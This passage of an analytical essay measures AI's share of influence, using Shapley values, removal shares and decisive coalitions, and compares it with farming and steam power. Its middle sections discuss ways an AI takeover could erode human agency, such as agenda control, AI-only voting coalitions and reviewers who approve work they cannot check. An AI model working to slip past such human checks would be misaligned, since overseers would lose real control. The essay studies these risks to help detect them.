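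A share can't show whether people have gained or lost power in absolute terms, so it helps to measure human power separately. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures it in bits, based on how many possible goals a person could attain and how reliably. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of eight goals they choose has 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and each doubling of the options adds another bit. Unreliable options count for much less. With the setting Heitzig and Potham favour, four goals that each have a 50% chance of success count only as much as one certain goal.

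Heitzig and Potham combine the results for many people with a formula that counts a gain for someone with little power more than the same gain for someone who already has a lot. A perfectly obedient AI army would barely raise the total by making a dictator stronger, and it could lower the total a great deal by taking options away from everyone else. AI's share of influence doesn't reflect who gains or loses power in this way. One weakness of their measure is that it gives all the goals on its list equal importance, so the freedom to choose among eight wallpapers can count as much as the freedom to choose among eight governments.

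### A worked example

The formula also needs AI's share within each domain, and there are at least three ways to calculate it. Suppose a company employs people and AI systems to develop medicines. The following figures are an illustration:

| Who takes part | Value of the medicines |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 |
| People alone | 60 |
| AI alone | 0 |
| People and AI together | 100 |

When people and AI develop drugs together, AI carries out 90% of the steps. It reads papers, proposes molecules and analyses results, while people choose the diseases and run the trials.

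The **activity share** is the fraction of the work that AI carries out, here 90%. It is the easiest measure to collect, but it gives every step equal weight, so choosing which disease to study counts as much as formatting a table. The result also depends on what counts as a single step. If the company's software recorded each table cell as a separate step, AI's activity share might rise to 99% without any change in the medicines.

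AI's **removal share** is the part of the result that would be lost without AI. Removing AI would lower the value from 100 to 60, so its removal share is 40%. Removing the people would lower the value to 0, so their removal share is 100%. The shares add up to 140% because the extra 40 that people and AI produce together is counted in both.

Nuño Sempere's essay *Shapley values* (2019) calls the amount lost in this way counterfactual impact, and argues that it can lead people to make bad choices. In one example, two donors can either give to the same charity, which needs both gifts and would do 15 units of good, or give to separate charities and do 10 units each. Each donor's counterfactual impact is 15 units if they give together, since the charity needs both gifts, but only 10 if they give separately. Donors who want to maximise their own counterfactual impact will therefore choose the joint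 gift, although the separate gifts would do 20 units of good in total.

Sempere prefers the **Shapley value**, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, records how much each adds on joining, and averages the result over every possible order. The medicine company has only two parties, so there are two orders:

- If people join first, they add 60, and AI then adds 40.
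- If AI joins first, it adds 0, and people then add 100.

AI's average is (40 + 0) ÷ 2 = 20. The average for people is (60 + 100) ÷ 2 = 80.

| Measure | AI | People | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity share | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Removal share | 40% | 100% | 140% |
| Shapley value | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The same AI in the same company therefore has a share of 90%, 40% or 20%, depending on the measure. Anyone who reports a share has to say which measure they used.

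*SAVOIR* (2026), which uses the Shapley value to divide credit among the remarks in a conversation, lists several of its attractive properties. The parties' values add up to the whole, two parties that contribute the same get the same value, and a party that never adds anything gets nothing. Values from separate tasks can also be added together. The formula for S needs shares that add up to 100% within each domain, so the Shapley value suits it better than removal shares, which don't add up to 100%.

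However, the Shapley value depends on who counts as a separate party. Suppose the company has nine employees, and its medicines are worth nothing if any one of them is missing. If each employee counts separately, AI adds its 40 only when it joins last, which happens in one-tenth of the possible orders. Its share falls from 20% to 4%, although the work hasn't changed. Dividing up the AI also lowers its share. If two suppliers offer equally good systems and either would be enough, their combined share is about 13% instead of 20%. For the world as a whole, there is no obvious reason to treat humanity as one party rather than as eight billion people, or as thousands of companies and governments.

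### What the measures reveal about dependence

The removal share depends on what people could do without AI, which can change. If the company's chemists rely on AI for twenty years and lose their skills, people alone might produce only 20 instead of 60. AI's removal share would then double from 40% to 80%, and its Shapley value from 20% to 40%, without any improvement in the AI. An estimate of the removal share should therefore specify how long people have to adapt to losing AI, such as a day or ten years, which would give them time to retrain.

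Now suppose AI learns to work alone and could produce 90 by itself, while people alone could still produce 60 and both together 100. AI's removal share remains 40%, and it might still carry out 90% of the steps. But the human removal share has fallen from 100% to 10%, and AI's Shapley value has risen from 20% to 65%. Someone who tracked only AI's removal share would miss that the company now depends much less on people, so it is just as important to measure how much would be lost without them.

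Some researchers doubt that any of these percentages means much. Lewontin (2006) uses the example of two men building a wall in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 essay on genetics. If both men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to judge who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin argued that when causes interact, dividing a single result between them is conceptually impossible.

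Lewontin also warned against a common way around the problem, asking how much of the *variation* in results comes from each cause. Suppose every pharmaceutical company used the same AI system equally. None of the differences between their results would come from AI, so a statistician might conclude that AI hardly mattered, even if every company would collapse without it. Lewontin recommended studying how the result changes with each combination of causes. For the medicine company, the four results are 0, 60, 0 and 100. Every share except the activity share can be calculated from those four numbers, but someone given only "20%" could not tell that AI alone produces nothing.

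Mathematicians have met the same difficulty. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which proposes rules for disclosing the use of AI in information theory, considers asking authors for a percentage split between people and machines. It recommends describing what each did instead, because the contributions can depend on each other. For example, a person might reformulate a problem so that an AI can prove an intermediate result, which the person then needs to finish the proof.

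Lewontin's objection is strong if a share is treated as a physical quantity like mass, but weaker if it is used as an agreed way to summarise results. The Shapley value divides the credit for a medicine by a rule that anyone can check, but it doesn't show how much of the medicine AI "really" made. A share of influence is most useful for comparing years under the same rule, with the underlying results published beside it.

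### Three hard cases

AI's share of influence should include systems that choose among many courses of action their users didn't specify. A driverless taxi qualifies because its passenger chooses only the destination, while the car decides when to brake and which way to turn. A thermostat also affects what happens, since it switches the heating on or off to reach a target temperature, and the pipes might freeze without it. But the owner chooses the temperature and the thermostat has only two options, so it is more reasonable to count its effects as the owner's influence through a simple tool. If every device like this counted as AI, AI's share would have been sizeable long before anyone built a language model.

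A search engine is harder to classify because people make the final choice. The mathematician Alvin Moon and the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux call this kind of influence agenda control. In RAND's 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux explains that the AI shapes which options people see but doesn't cast a vote. People can't object to losing an option if they never knew about it.

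Suppose an employer receives 3,000 applications, an AI system picks three, and a committee of people chooses one. The committee makes the final decision, but AI has reduced the field by a factor of 1,000 and the committee by a factor of three. If we count how many times each halves the field, AI does so about ten times and the committee fewer than two. By that measure, AI made about 86% of the selection. A search engine similarly narrows the field, but its removal share depends on the alternative. Without any search engine, people would find far less, but with a rival engine they might find nearly the same pages. Comparing it with a rival better shows how much its particular ranking matters. The company that designed the ranking does most of the delegating of that influence, and the person searching does some.

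Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, offer a more direct way to measure who decides within a group. They look for decisive coalitions, which can settle a question if their members agree, and especially for minimal ones, which can't lose a member and still decide. They then track how large those coalitions are and how many of their members are people. Suppose a committee has three people and two AI systems, and any three votes win. Each of the ten minimal coalitions includes at least one person, but only one consists entirely of people. If the committee adds two more AI systems and requires four votes out of seven, the four AI systems can decide everything on their own.

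This method suits governments and company boards better than the activity share, because it measures the power to decide instead of the number of documents written. But it can give AI a share of zero in the hiring example, since only people sit on the committee. Moon and Boudreaux therefore treat agenda control as a separate way for people to lose agency, alongside removing people from decisions and giving AI systems votes.

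The third case is a person who approves work without being able to check it. For example, a city might require an engineer's signature before anyone can build a bridge that AI has designed, even though she can't follow the AI's calculations. If she refuses to sign, there will be no bridge, so her removal share is 100%. But if she would sign a dangerous design as readily as a safe one, her approval has no effect on which bridge the city gets.

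Her approval should therefore count as human influence only to the extent that it responds to the quality of the work. Boudreaux suggests looking at how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. A low override rate could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is paying attention. An employer could find out which by slipping known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewers catch, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to luggage scans.

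Even a reviewer who catches every error may be judging the work by standards that AI suggested. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that AI can influence people's goals and judgements through its suggestions, clarifying questions and alternatives, and that this influence is hard to detect from the finished work alone. Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he consults a model because he worries he would otherwise accept whatever it gave him. He also feels that AI has increased his agency in many ways, since he can now write apps and build simulations he never expected to be able to make.

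The number of AI systems also matters. Christiano asked readers to imagine a minority of 7 billion people managing the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers. Even if everyone on Earth took part, each person would supervise a thousand workers, and checking each worker's output for a minute a day would take nearly 17 hours. People could still set general goals and investigate a few cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore defines human agency by whether people can in practice shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI through suitable institutions. By that standard, a government could delegate nearly all its routine decisions and keep a great deal of influence if it could still discover mistakes and change course.

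### How large is large?

A simple reason to set the threshold at one half is that above it, more deliberate influence runs through AI than through everything else. This threshold also resembles Karnofsky's work test, in which AI could do the work that earns more than half of the world's wages. But Dewey's comparison with energy suggests a higher threshold. On his chart, traditional biofuels shrank to a very small percentage of the total, which would correspond to an AI share of perhaps 90%.

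There are also reasons for a threshold lower than one half. Christiano's figure of 30% was only an illustration, but a single company with that much of the world's resources would be more powerful than any company in history. And if AI controlled all weapons, its total share of influence could still be as low as 20% under equal weights. One half is best treated as a convention, like the age at which someone becomes an adult.

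Because the weights are so uncertain, it would be safer to say that AI has passed the threshold only if its share exceeds one half under every set of weights with serious support. The share should also stay above one half for years, because a brief war between automated armies might raise it that high temporarily. In the table of five domains, AI falls short under all three sets of weights. If its share were 70% in every domain, its overall share would be 70% under any weights.

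### Compared with definitions by effect

AI could pass this threshold without causing a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Suppose AI took over most of the work in the world's offices, laboratories and ministries but produced about the same goods, discoveries and laws as people had. Its activity share would be very large, but daily life might hardly change. Such AI wouldn't be transformative under Karnofsky's rough definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would object similarly, since they favoured the term "transformative AI" for directing attention to AI's impact on society.

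AI could also transform the economy while its activity share stayed tiny. If an AI system that worked only in chemistry invented an extremely cheap source of energy, people might use it to rebuild the whole economy, but they would make nearly all the decisions about power stations, factories and cities themselves. AI's removal share could be large, but only if nobody would otherwise have made the same invention. A definition by effect handles this case better because it doesn't require AI to keep exercising influence after the discovery.

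A share of influence is the better measure when power changes hands without much economic growth. If a government replaced its judges and generals with AI, output might stay the same for years, and neither Cotra's growth threshold nor the productivity threshold would detect the change. Moon and Boudreaux's coalitions would show it immediately. Dividing the share into delegated and autonomous influence also shows whether people still choose the goals, which growth figures can't show.

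Definitions by effect also face the problem of attribution. To say that AI caused a tenfold acceleration in growth, an economist has to estimate how fast the economy would have grown without it, which is the removal share in another form. But the economist can start from published statistics on output, and nobody publishes any on influence. Expressing the share as a number might reduce the misunderstanding that Muehlhauser complained about, since "more than half of all deliberate influence" is harder to confuse with a fourth industrial revolution. It could also suggest false precision, because two careful researchers might estimate 20% and 90% for the same AI systems.

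## The agricultural revolution as a yardstick

Foragers live on wild plants and animals, while farmers decide which plants and animals breed, and where. *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies* defines hunting and gathering as living on species whose reproduction people do not directly control. Farming therefore gave people a new kind of influence over the living world, and this influence can be treated as a share, much like AI's.

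### What farming changed

A hectare of wild grassland feeds few people because most of what grows there isn't edible. If people clear it and sow wheat, most of what grows is food. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2011) doubts much of the usual story about early farming, but he sees little question that farming raised the output of a given piece of land.

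Grain ripens within a few weeks but people eat all year, so farmers had to store it. KUNC's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013) describes grain stores in Jordan that are 11,000 to 12,000 years old. Stored grain and livestock are worth stealing. Bowles suggests that farmers may have armed themselves more heavily to protect both, and that their weapons and greater numbers then let them push neighbouring foragers off the land.

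Storage may also help explain why states formed in some farming regions and not in others. Roots and tubers yield a lot of food, but Mayshar and colleagues (2019) point out that they are about 70% water, rot soon after harvest and don't all ripen in one season. That makes them hard to tax. Cereal farmers have to store most of a year's food in one place, where a tax collector can find it. Higher yields alone were not enough to create a surplus, since farmers could have worked less instead.

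Rulers who collected grain needed records. According to *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin*, people have farmed the land between the Tigris and the Euphrates since about 8500 BC and left many clay tablets with administrative information. The earliest of these tablets date from a little before 3000 BC, more than 5,000 years after farming began there.

### Where farming began and how it spread

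Farming began independently at least six to ten times according to *Spread of the cycles*, and a dozen times according to *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*. Either number makes it hard to regard farming as one people's lucky accident. The dates in the table come from *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023), which reviews the arrival of farming region by region.

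| Region | How farming came | Years ago |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levant | People domesticated local species | Heavier use of cereals from about 13,000, farming well under way by 9,000 |
| China | People domesticated local species | Millet 10,300–8,700, rice 6,900–6,600 |
| Southern Europe | Farmers moved in and local foragers took up farming | 8,000–7,500 |
| Nile Valley | Crops and methods came from the Levant almost complete | 7,500 |
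| South Asia | Local species, later joined by crops from west and east | Rice by 9,000, dependence on farming only after 4,000 |
| Baltic | Gradual adoption, with crops poorly suited to the north | Pottery from 7,400, large-scale farming about 4,000 |

Farming took about 5,000 years to spread the roughly 3,000 kilometres from the Levant to the Baltic, an average of 600 metres a year. New tools didn't always change how people lived. Temple, Zariņa and colleagues (2026) studied people from the cemetery of Zvejnieki in Latvia who still hunted, fished and gathered in the Late Neolithic (*Biomechanical evidence for occupational specialization in Mesolithic-Neolithic hunter-gatherers from Zvejnieki, Latvia*).

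### More births

About 4 million people lived in 10,000 BC and about 10 million in 7000 BC, according to HYDE, a database of past populations that Karnofsky cites in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* These are educated guesses, and agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because sources can draw on the same earlier estimates. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that the economist Angus Maddison, whose long-run figures are widely used, relied heavily on a single 1978 book for his population estimates before 1500.

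If the HYDE figures are roughly right, the world's population grew by about 0.03% a year. A village of 200 people growing at that rate would gain one or two people in 25 years. But archaeologists think early farming communities grew far faster for a while. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* gives a rate of 1–2% a year for the first stage of the Neolithic demographic transition. At 1% a year, 4 million people would become 10 million in less than a century. These bursts of growth must therefore have been local and short, and the usual explanation is that deaths, especially of infants, soon caught up with births.

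The main evidence for more births comes from the skeletons of young people. The archaeologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel compared about 200 cemeteries using an index of how many of the dead were young. *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios* describes this index, which is the number of people who died between the ages of 5 and 19 divided by the number who died at 5 or older. It leaves out younger children, whose remains are often missing from cemeteries. A growing population has many children for every old person, so a larger share of its dead are young even if each child is as likely to survive as before. If people aged 5 to 19 made up 15% of the skeletons aged 5 or older in a region's forager cemeteries and 25% in its farmers' cemeteries, Bocquet-Appel would interpret the increase as a rise in births.

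He found an abrupt increase of this kind when farming began. In *When the world's population took off* (2011), he estimated the overall rise at about two births per woman. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, a review by Wells and Stock (2020), reports his much larger estimate for the Levant, a rise from 4.5 births per woman to 10. Women who moved camp less often could have children closer together, and cereal porridge let them wean babies earlier. At Grad-Starčevo in Serbia, archaeologists found Neolithic bone spoons with babies' tooth marks (*Bone spoons for prehistoric babies*).

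The index is imperfect because deaths among older children could also raise it, many cemeteries are small, and people often used the same one for centuries. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* therefore compared it with the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, on the assumption that more people leave more remains, and found that the two measures agreed. Genetic evidence also points to population growth around the time farming arrived in Europe, Africa and south-east Asia. However, *An earlier revolution* found that the ancestors of today's food producers already outnumbered the ancestors of today's foragers about 20,000 years ago, so farming probably sped up the growth of an existing gap.

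### Less food for an hour's work

One natural explanation for why people took up farming is that it was an easier way to get food. Bowles tested this by estimating how many calories an hour of work produced. For farmers, he used records of people who grew cereals with hand tools and without draught animals. He counted only the edible part of the harvest, allowed for grain that rotted in storage or was kept as seed, and included the time spent husking and grinding the rest. He also raised the farmers' figures by 8%, because the first farmers probably had more land to choose from.

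Farmers produced an average of 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work, and foragers 1,662. At those rates, 2,000 kilocalories took a farmer almost two hours and a forager 72 minutes. Farming was also riskier, because one bad season could ruin a whole village's crop. Farmers also had to wait months for their food. After adjusting for the risk and the delay, Bowles estimated that farming produced 58% as much per hour as foraging.

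His records come from recent people, so they may misrepresent the first farmers, but most of the likely errors favour farming. Modern cereals yield far more than the first crops did, recent farmers have metal tools, and recent foragers live mostly on land that farmers didn't want. The bigger problem is that the foragers' results vary widely and come from few groups. The difference is very clear in one of his statistical tests but only borderline significant in another. The evidence is therefore strong enough to reject the idea that farming clearly gave a better return, but not to establish that its return was only 58% as high.

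Bowles thinks a forager could still gain by farming a little, because her least rewarding hour of foraging, perhaps spent collecting tiny seeds, might yield less than an hour in a garden. This reasoning can't explain why people later gave up almost all foraging, including the most rewarding kinds. Bowles answers that farming could spread without making life easier for anyone, as long as farming groups had more children or won more fights.

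Output per hour might therefore have fallen at the start of the agricultural revolution. A definition of transformative AI based on productivity might then have excluded, for centuries, one of the two transitions that set the scale.

### The share that ran through farming

The simplest measure of farming's share is the percentage of people who lived by it. Karnofsky assumes that all population growth after 10,000 BC took place in farming societies, so the number of foragers stayed at about 4 million. The table uses this assumption to calculate the percentage roughly from the two HYDE figures and, for the later dates, from rounded modern estimates.

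| Date | World population | Share living by farming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | about 0% |
| 7000 BC | 10 million | 60% |
| AD 1 | 200 million | 98% |
| AD 1500 | 450 million | 99% |

The last two rows are fairly reliable, since even 10 million foragers would have been a small minority by then. The figure for 7000 BC is probably too high, because farming had hardly reached Europe or the Nile Valley, and many people who grew crops in the Levant and China still got much of their food from the wild. Karnofsky, however, thinks his assumption is more likely to understate the speed of the change, because some foragers became farmers. On his assumption, farming passed one half after about 23 centuries, around 7700 BC, but a date a few thousand years later seems more plausible.

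Measured by land, the share grew much more slowly. Foragers still occupied a third of the globe in AD 1500, including all of Australia and most of North America. After 11,500 years, farming and herding societies therefore had 99% of the people but at most two thirds of the land. Neither share is obviously the right measure of influence over plants and animals. People control a hectare of irrigated barley much more closely than a hectare where they graze goats, and foragers also had some influence, since in many regions they managed wild plants long before anyone farmed.

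The weights matter less for crops and livestock themselves. Wild wheat spreads its seed by dropping its ripe grains, but farmers had changed wheat so much that the grains stayed on the stalk until someone harvested them. The plant had come to depend on people. Foragers had never gained that kind of influence by gathering.

### Whether life got worse

Farming gave people collectively more power over nature, but it may have left the average person worse off. Wells and Stock's review cites 14 analyses, from several continents, in which people became shorter around the transition to farming. Short adults often had too little food or too many infections as children. In the Nile Basin, the share of people with defects in their tooth enamel, another sign of childhood stress, rose from about 40% to 70% when farming began. The review also reports more tuberculosis, tooth decay and gum disease. People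 lived closer to one another, to their waste and to their animals, and ate a narrower range of food.

Height is difficult evidence to interpret because it also depends on ancestry. In much of Europe, farmers from the Near East replaced or mixed with the local foragers, and *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that people's genes for height changed sharply at the same time. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of genes from other causes. They measured 167 ancient Europeans and used DNA from the same skeletons to predict each person's height. Relative to these predictions, Neolithic people were 3.82 cm shorter than earlier people. When the researchers adjusted further for ancestry, the gap fell to 2.82 cm, and chance alone would produce a gap that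 large about one time in eight. Only 23 of the skeletons were from before the Neolithic, and the genetic scores explained only about 8% of the differences in height, so the result is suggestive at best.

The 2023 study by Stock and colleagues is a more serious challenge. They estimated the height of 3,507 people from 366 sites and arranged them by date instead of sorting them into foragers and farmers. In most regions, people had become smaller before farming began. Men in the Levant had been getting shorter since about 20,000 years ago, but their height stayed about the same for thousands of years after farming was established. In China height changed little, in South Asia both sexes became shorter, and in central and northern Europe people grew taller, possibly because they drank milk. Stock had also co-written the earlier review, which called the evidence for shrinking bodies relatively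 consistent.

Regional studies can still find damage to health. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 adults from central and south-east Europe and reports impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

Small holes in the skull are weaker evidence of anaemia or poor health than many archaeologists have long assumed. In *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025) examined scans of 375 living adults, all about 40 or older, from the Tsimane, a people who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. They found holes in the eye sockets of 23 people and in the skull vault of 46. Those with holes in their eye sockets had a higher risk of tuberculosis and some signs of weaker immunity, but neither kind of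 hole was linked to anaemia.

Life expectancy doesn't settle the matter either. Wells and Stock cite averages of 21.6 years for foragers, 21.2 for people who kept gardens and 24.9 for farmers, but the differences aren't statistically significant. They add that people could have lived just as long in worse health.

Karnofsky also thinks life got worse, but for reasons that are harder to see in bones. Settled societies had permanent rulers and often slaves, and he estimates that violent deaths were perhaps twice as common as among nomadic foragers. He calls this a guess and says he could easily change his mind, partly because nobody knows what share of people were nomadic before farming. He guesses 75%, the middle of a range from 50% to 100%.

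The evidence that farming increased infectious disease seems fairly strong, and the evidence that it made people shorter is mixed. None of it shows a clear improvement for the average person in the first few thousand years. The size of a transition is therefore not a measure of its benefit, even if the sceptics are right that health didn't decline.

In *The False Calm Before Steam*, the economist Brad DeLong measures human technology by multiplying average income by the square root of population, so a world with four times as many people at the same income scores twice as high. His rough figures for this index rise from 0.062 in 8000 BC to 0.147 in 1000 BC. People had become much more capable, but most of the gains went to supporting a larger population rather than raising average income. DeLong admits that the square root is a convenient choice, and the index leaves out what he calls technologies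 of domination.

A transition as large as the agricultural revolution could therefore make humanity as a whole more powerful, and a few rulers especially so, while leaving most people sicker or less free for a hundred generations.

### Slow, unplanned and hard to undo

People in the Levant began farming without planning to found an agricultural civilisation. About 14,000 years ago, people at Jeftelik in Syria cut some wild cereals with sickles, but *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* concludes that this was a minor way of getting plant food. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* describes domestication as a series of small steps that each gave people slightly more control over their food. Someone who weeded a patch of wild barley or saved some seed was solving that year's problem. Bowles notes that people could have domesticated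 a wild cereal in fewer than ten generations, whereas rice in China may have taken up to 5,000 years, much longer than it should have if anyone had been aiming to domesticate it.

At first, people who took up farming could go back to foraging. *Spread of the cycles* explains this by population density. Where people are few, foraging yields more for the effort because wild food is plentiful. As the population grows, foragers have to walk further for less food, while a farmer with spare land can clear another field and get about the same return as before. Farming becomes worthwhile above some critical density, and if the population falls below it again, people may go back to foraging, as some groups did.

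Farming let the population grow too large to live on wild food. If the world had given up agriculture in AD 1500, and wild food could have supported 40 million people (ten times the population of 10,000 BC), more than nine out of ten people would have starved. In the terms used for AI, farming's removal share had risen above 90%. Humanity as a whole could no longer give up farming, though a single village might have done so if its neighbours left it any land.

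This fits Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's idea of practical irreversibility. It also suggests that the change became irreversible when there were more people than wild food could support, a number nobody at the time could have known. In the Levant, that point may have come thousands of years before there was writing to record it.

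## The Industrial Revolution as a yardstick

Historians have far better data on the Industrial Revolution than on early farming, because people at the time recorded wages, deaths and the number of engines. They usually date Britain's Industrial Revolution to about 1760–1830. They still disagree about how fast it was, who gained from it and how much of it was due to steam, but they can base their arguments on these data.

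### Six measures over three thousand years

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser tried to work out the size of the change. He listed what he considered fundamental to human well-being and looked for measures of each that went back to 1000 BC. He found nothing usable for how happy people felt or how much they trusted one another. For the rest, he chose six measures:

- life expectancy at birth, for physical health
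- GDP per head, for average income
- the share of people in extreme poverty, because an extra dollar matters more to someone who has very few
- energy capture, which is the energy people obtain from all sources, food included, per person per day
- war-making capacity, as a stand-in for technology in general
- the share of people living in democracies, for political freedom

War-making capacity is an odd measure of well-being, but Muehlhauser reasoned that a society that can send bombs around the world in hours can probably send people and goods just as quickly, and that historians have recorded wars in unusual detail. He would have preferred to measure political freedom by the share of people who were not enslaved, but he couldn't estimate that share. Serfdom had largely replaced slavery in northern Europe by the late Middle Ages, while slavery flourished elsewhere.

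World life expectancy stayed between about 25 and 30 years until industrialisation and reached about 66 by 2000. By comparison, Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add less than three years to life expectancy in the United States. Before 1800, nearly everyone lived in extreme poverty and less than 1% of people lived in a democracy. The table gives the other three measures. The GDP figures are DeLong's, in 1990 dollars. The energy and war-making figures come from an index by the Stanford historian Ian Morris, *Social Development* (2010), and cover only the most developed part of the West.

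| Measure | 1800 | 1900 | 2000 | Part of the rise that came after 1900 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World GDP per head | about $200 | $679 | $6,539 | 92% |
| Energy capture (kilocalories per person per day) | 38,000 | 92,000 | 230,000 | 72% |
| War-making capacity (points) | 0.5 | 5 | 250 | 98% |

Other famous events barely show on Muehlhauser's charts. He estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, the First World War 0.8%, the influenza of 1918–19 3.3% and the Second World War 2.9%. These estimates are rough; his plausible range for the Black Death is 21 to 68 million deaths. The world's population usually recovered from such losses within a few decades. In Morris's figures, energy capture in the West fell only from 27,000 to 26,000 kilocalories between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death.

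These events look small partly because per-person averages leave out the dead. If a third of a village dies and the survivors live as before, its average income stays the same. An event can therefore be among the worst in history and still be small by a yardstick that measures lasting changes in how people live.

The Scientific Revolution of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries looks small for a different reason. It changed what a few scholars knew long before it affected what most people ate or earned. Energy capture in the West rose from 27,000 kilocalories in 1500 to 32,000 in 1700, barely more than the 31,000 that Morris gives for the Roman Empire's core in AD 1. But if industry depended on the new science, the Scientific Revolution deserves some credit for the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser mentions a longer chain, which he considers possible but very speculative, in which the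 Black Death led to the Renaissance, then to modern science and finally to industry. His charts show when the effects of a change appeared, which may be centuries after its causes.

### How Morris scored energy and war

Morris wanted to explain why the West came to dominate the world, so at each date he compared the most developed regions of the West and the East. The leading Western region was around the eastern Mediterranean for most of history, shifted towards north-western Europe after 1400 and was in North America by 2000. His Western energy figures therefore describe Europeans in 1800 but Americans in 2000. Muehlhauser guesses that figures for the whole world would show a somewhat gentler rise.

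To estimate energy capture, Morris started with the best-documented periods. He had good statistics for 2000, and for 1900 and 1800 he combined data on fossil fuels and population with estimates of the wood, crops and other plant material that people used. For 1700 he had to guess, but he could narrow the range. If people had already captured more than 35,000 kilocalories a day, the rise to 38,000 by 1800 would be too small to explain where the new industries got their energy. If they had captured fewer than 30,000, it would be hard to explain how trade, industry and farming had grown so much since 1400. He chose 32,000 and thought he was probably within 10% of the true figure.

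Estimates for ancient Rome vary much more. Wages in the city could buy the equivalent of 15,500 to 43,000 kilocalories a day, while estimates based on the whole empire's output run from about 7,000 to 13,000 per working day. Morris thought the output figures left out much of the fuel and building material that people used, so he settled on a number far above them.

The war-making scores involve much more guesswork. They depend on how many fighters a society could field, the range and force of their weapons, how quickly they could move, and factors that are harder to measure, such as morale and leadership. Morris gave the United States in 2000 the maximum of 250 points. He judged that Western forces became ten times as powerful between 1800 and 1900, and fifty times as powerful between 1900 and 2000. A trained infantryman in 1800 fired about four shots a minute and had little chance of hitting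 anyone more than 75 metres away. A modern assault rifle can fire more than 700 rounds a minute and is accurate at over 500 metres.

No formula turns such facts into a single ratio. Morris calls his figure of fifty "no more than a guesstimate" and thinks a hundred is just as plausible. He also thinks the ratio for the nineteenth century could easily be twenty instead of ten. His preferred ratios imply that war-making capacity grew 500-fold between 1800 and 2000, while the alternatives imply 2,000-fold growth.

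This large uncertainty does little damage to Muehlhauser's study. Morris's war-making score only quadrupled between 1500 and 1800, so even the lower figure for the next two centuries is far larger. The uncertainty would matter much more for a claim that AI had caused, for example, half as much change as the Industrial Revolution.

### What the six measures leave out

The long flat lines before 1800 are partly assumptions. Muehlhauser drew slowly rising lines for life expectancy and poverty without data for each century, because historians believe that little changed. His democracy line is at zero before 1800 because the dataset begins that year. He believes better data would show much the same pattern, and he is probably right about poverty and life expectancy, but the smoothness of the lines is not evidence that nothing happened.

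The six measures are also related, so they don't count as six independent pieces of evidence. When people use more energy, they usually produce more, and when they produce more, fewer of them are poor. If all six charts bend upwards at about the same time, they may largely show the same event.

A more serious problem is that most of the rise came after 1900 (see the last column of the table), when people also had electricity, oil and much better medicine. Muehlhauser assumes that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of the whole change, but he says this is "quite plausibly wrong" and hard to prove. If we credit the Industrial Revolution with everything up to 2000, we are measuring two centuries of inventions, many of which nobody in 1830 had thought of, and a new technology will look small beside that total for a long time, however important it is.

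Democracy is the hardest of the six to interpret. Industry may have helped bring it about by creating cities and an organised working class, though China has industrialised on a vast scale without becoming a democracy. Democracy may also have helped spread the benefits of industry. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and that workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. They think this is an important reason workers gained so little at first.

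### Steam's share of British power

The historian John Kanefsky estimated how much power British industry got from steam, water and wind. Crafts (2003) used these estimates in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* to study how much steam contributed to economic growth. The last column below is steam's share of the combined power from all three sources.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Wind (horsepower) | Steam's share |
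| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | 98% |

Steam power caught up with water power only around 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Water power kept growing until at least 1870, so for a century people used more of it even as steam's share rose. Steam still supplied slightly less than half of this power at the end of the Industrial Revolution, as historians usually date it. If the outcome was already settled by 1810, as Muehlhauser suggests it may have been, steam's share was probably well below half at the time.

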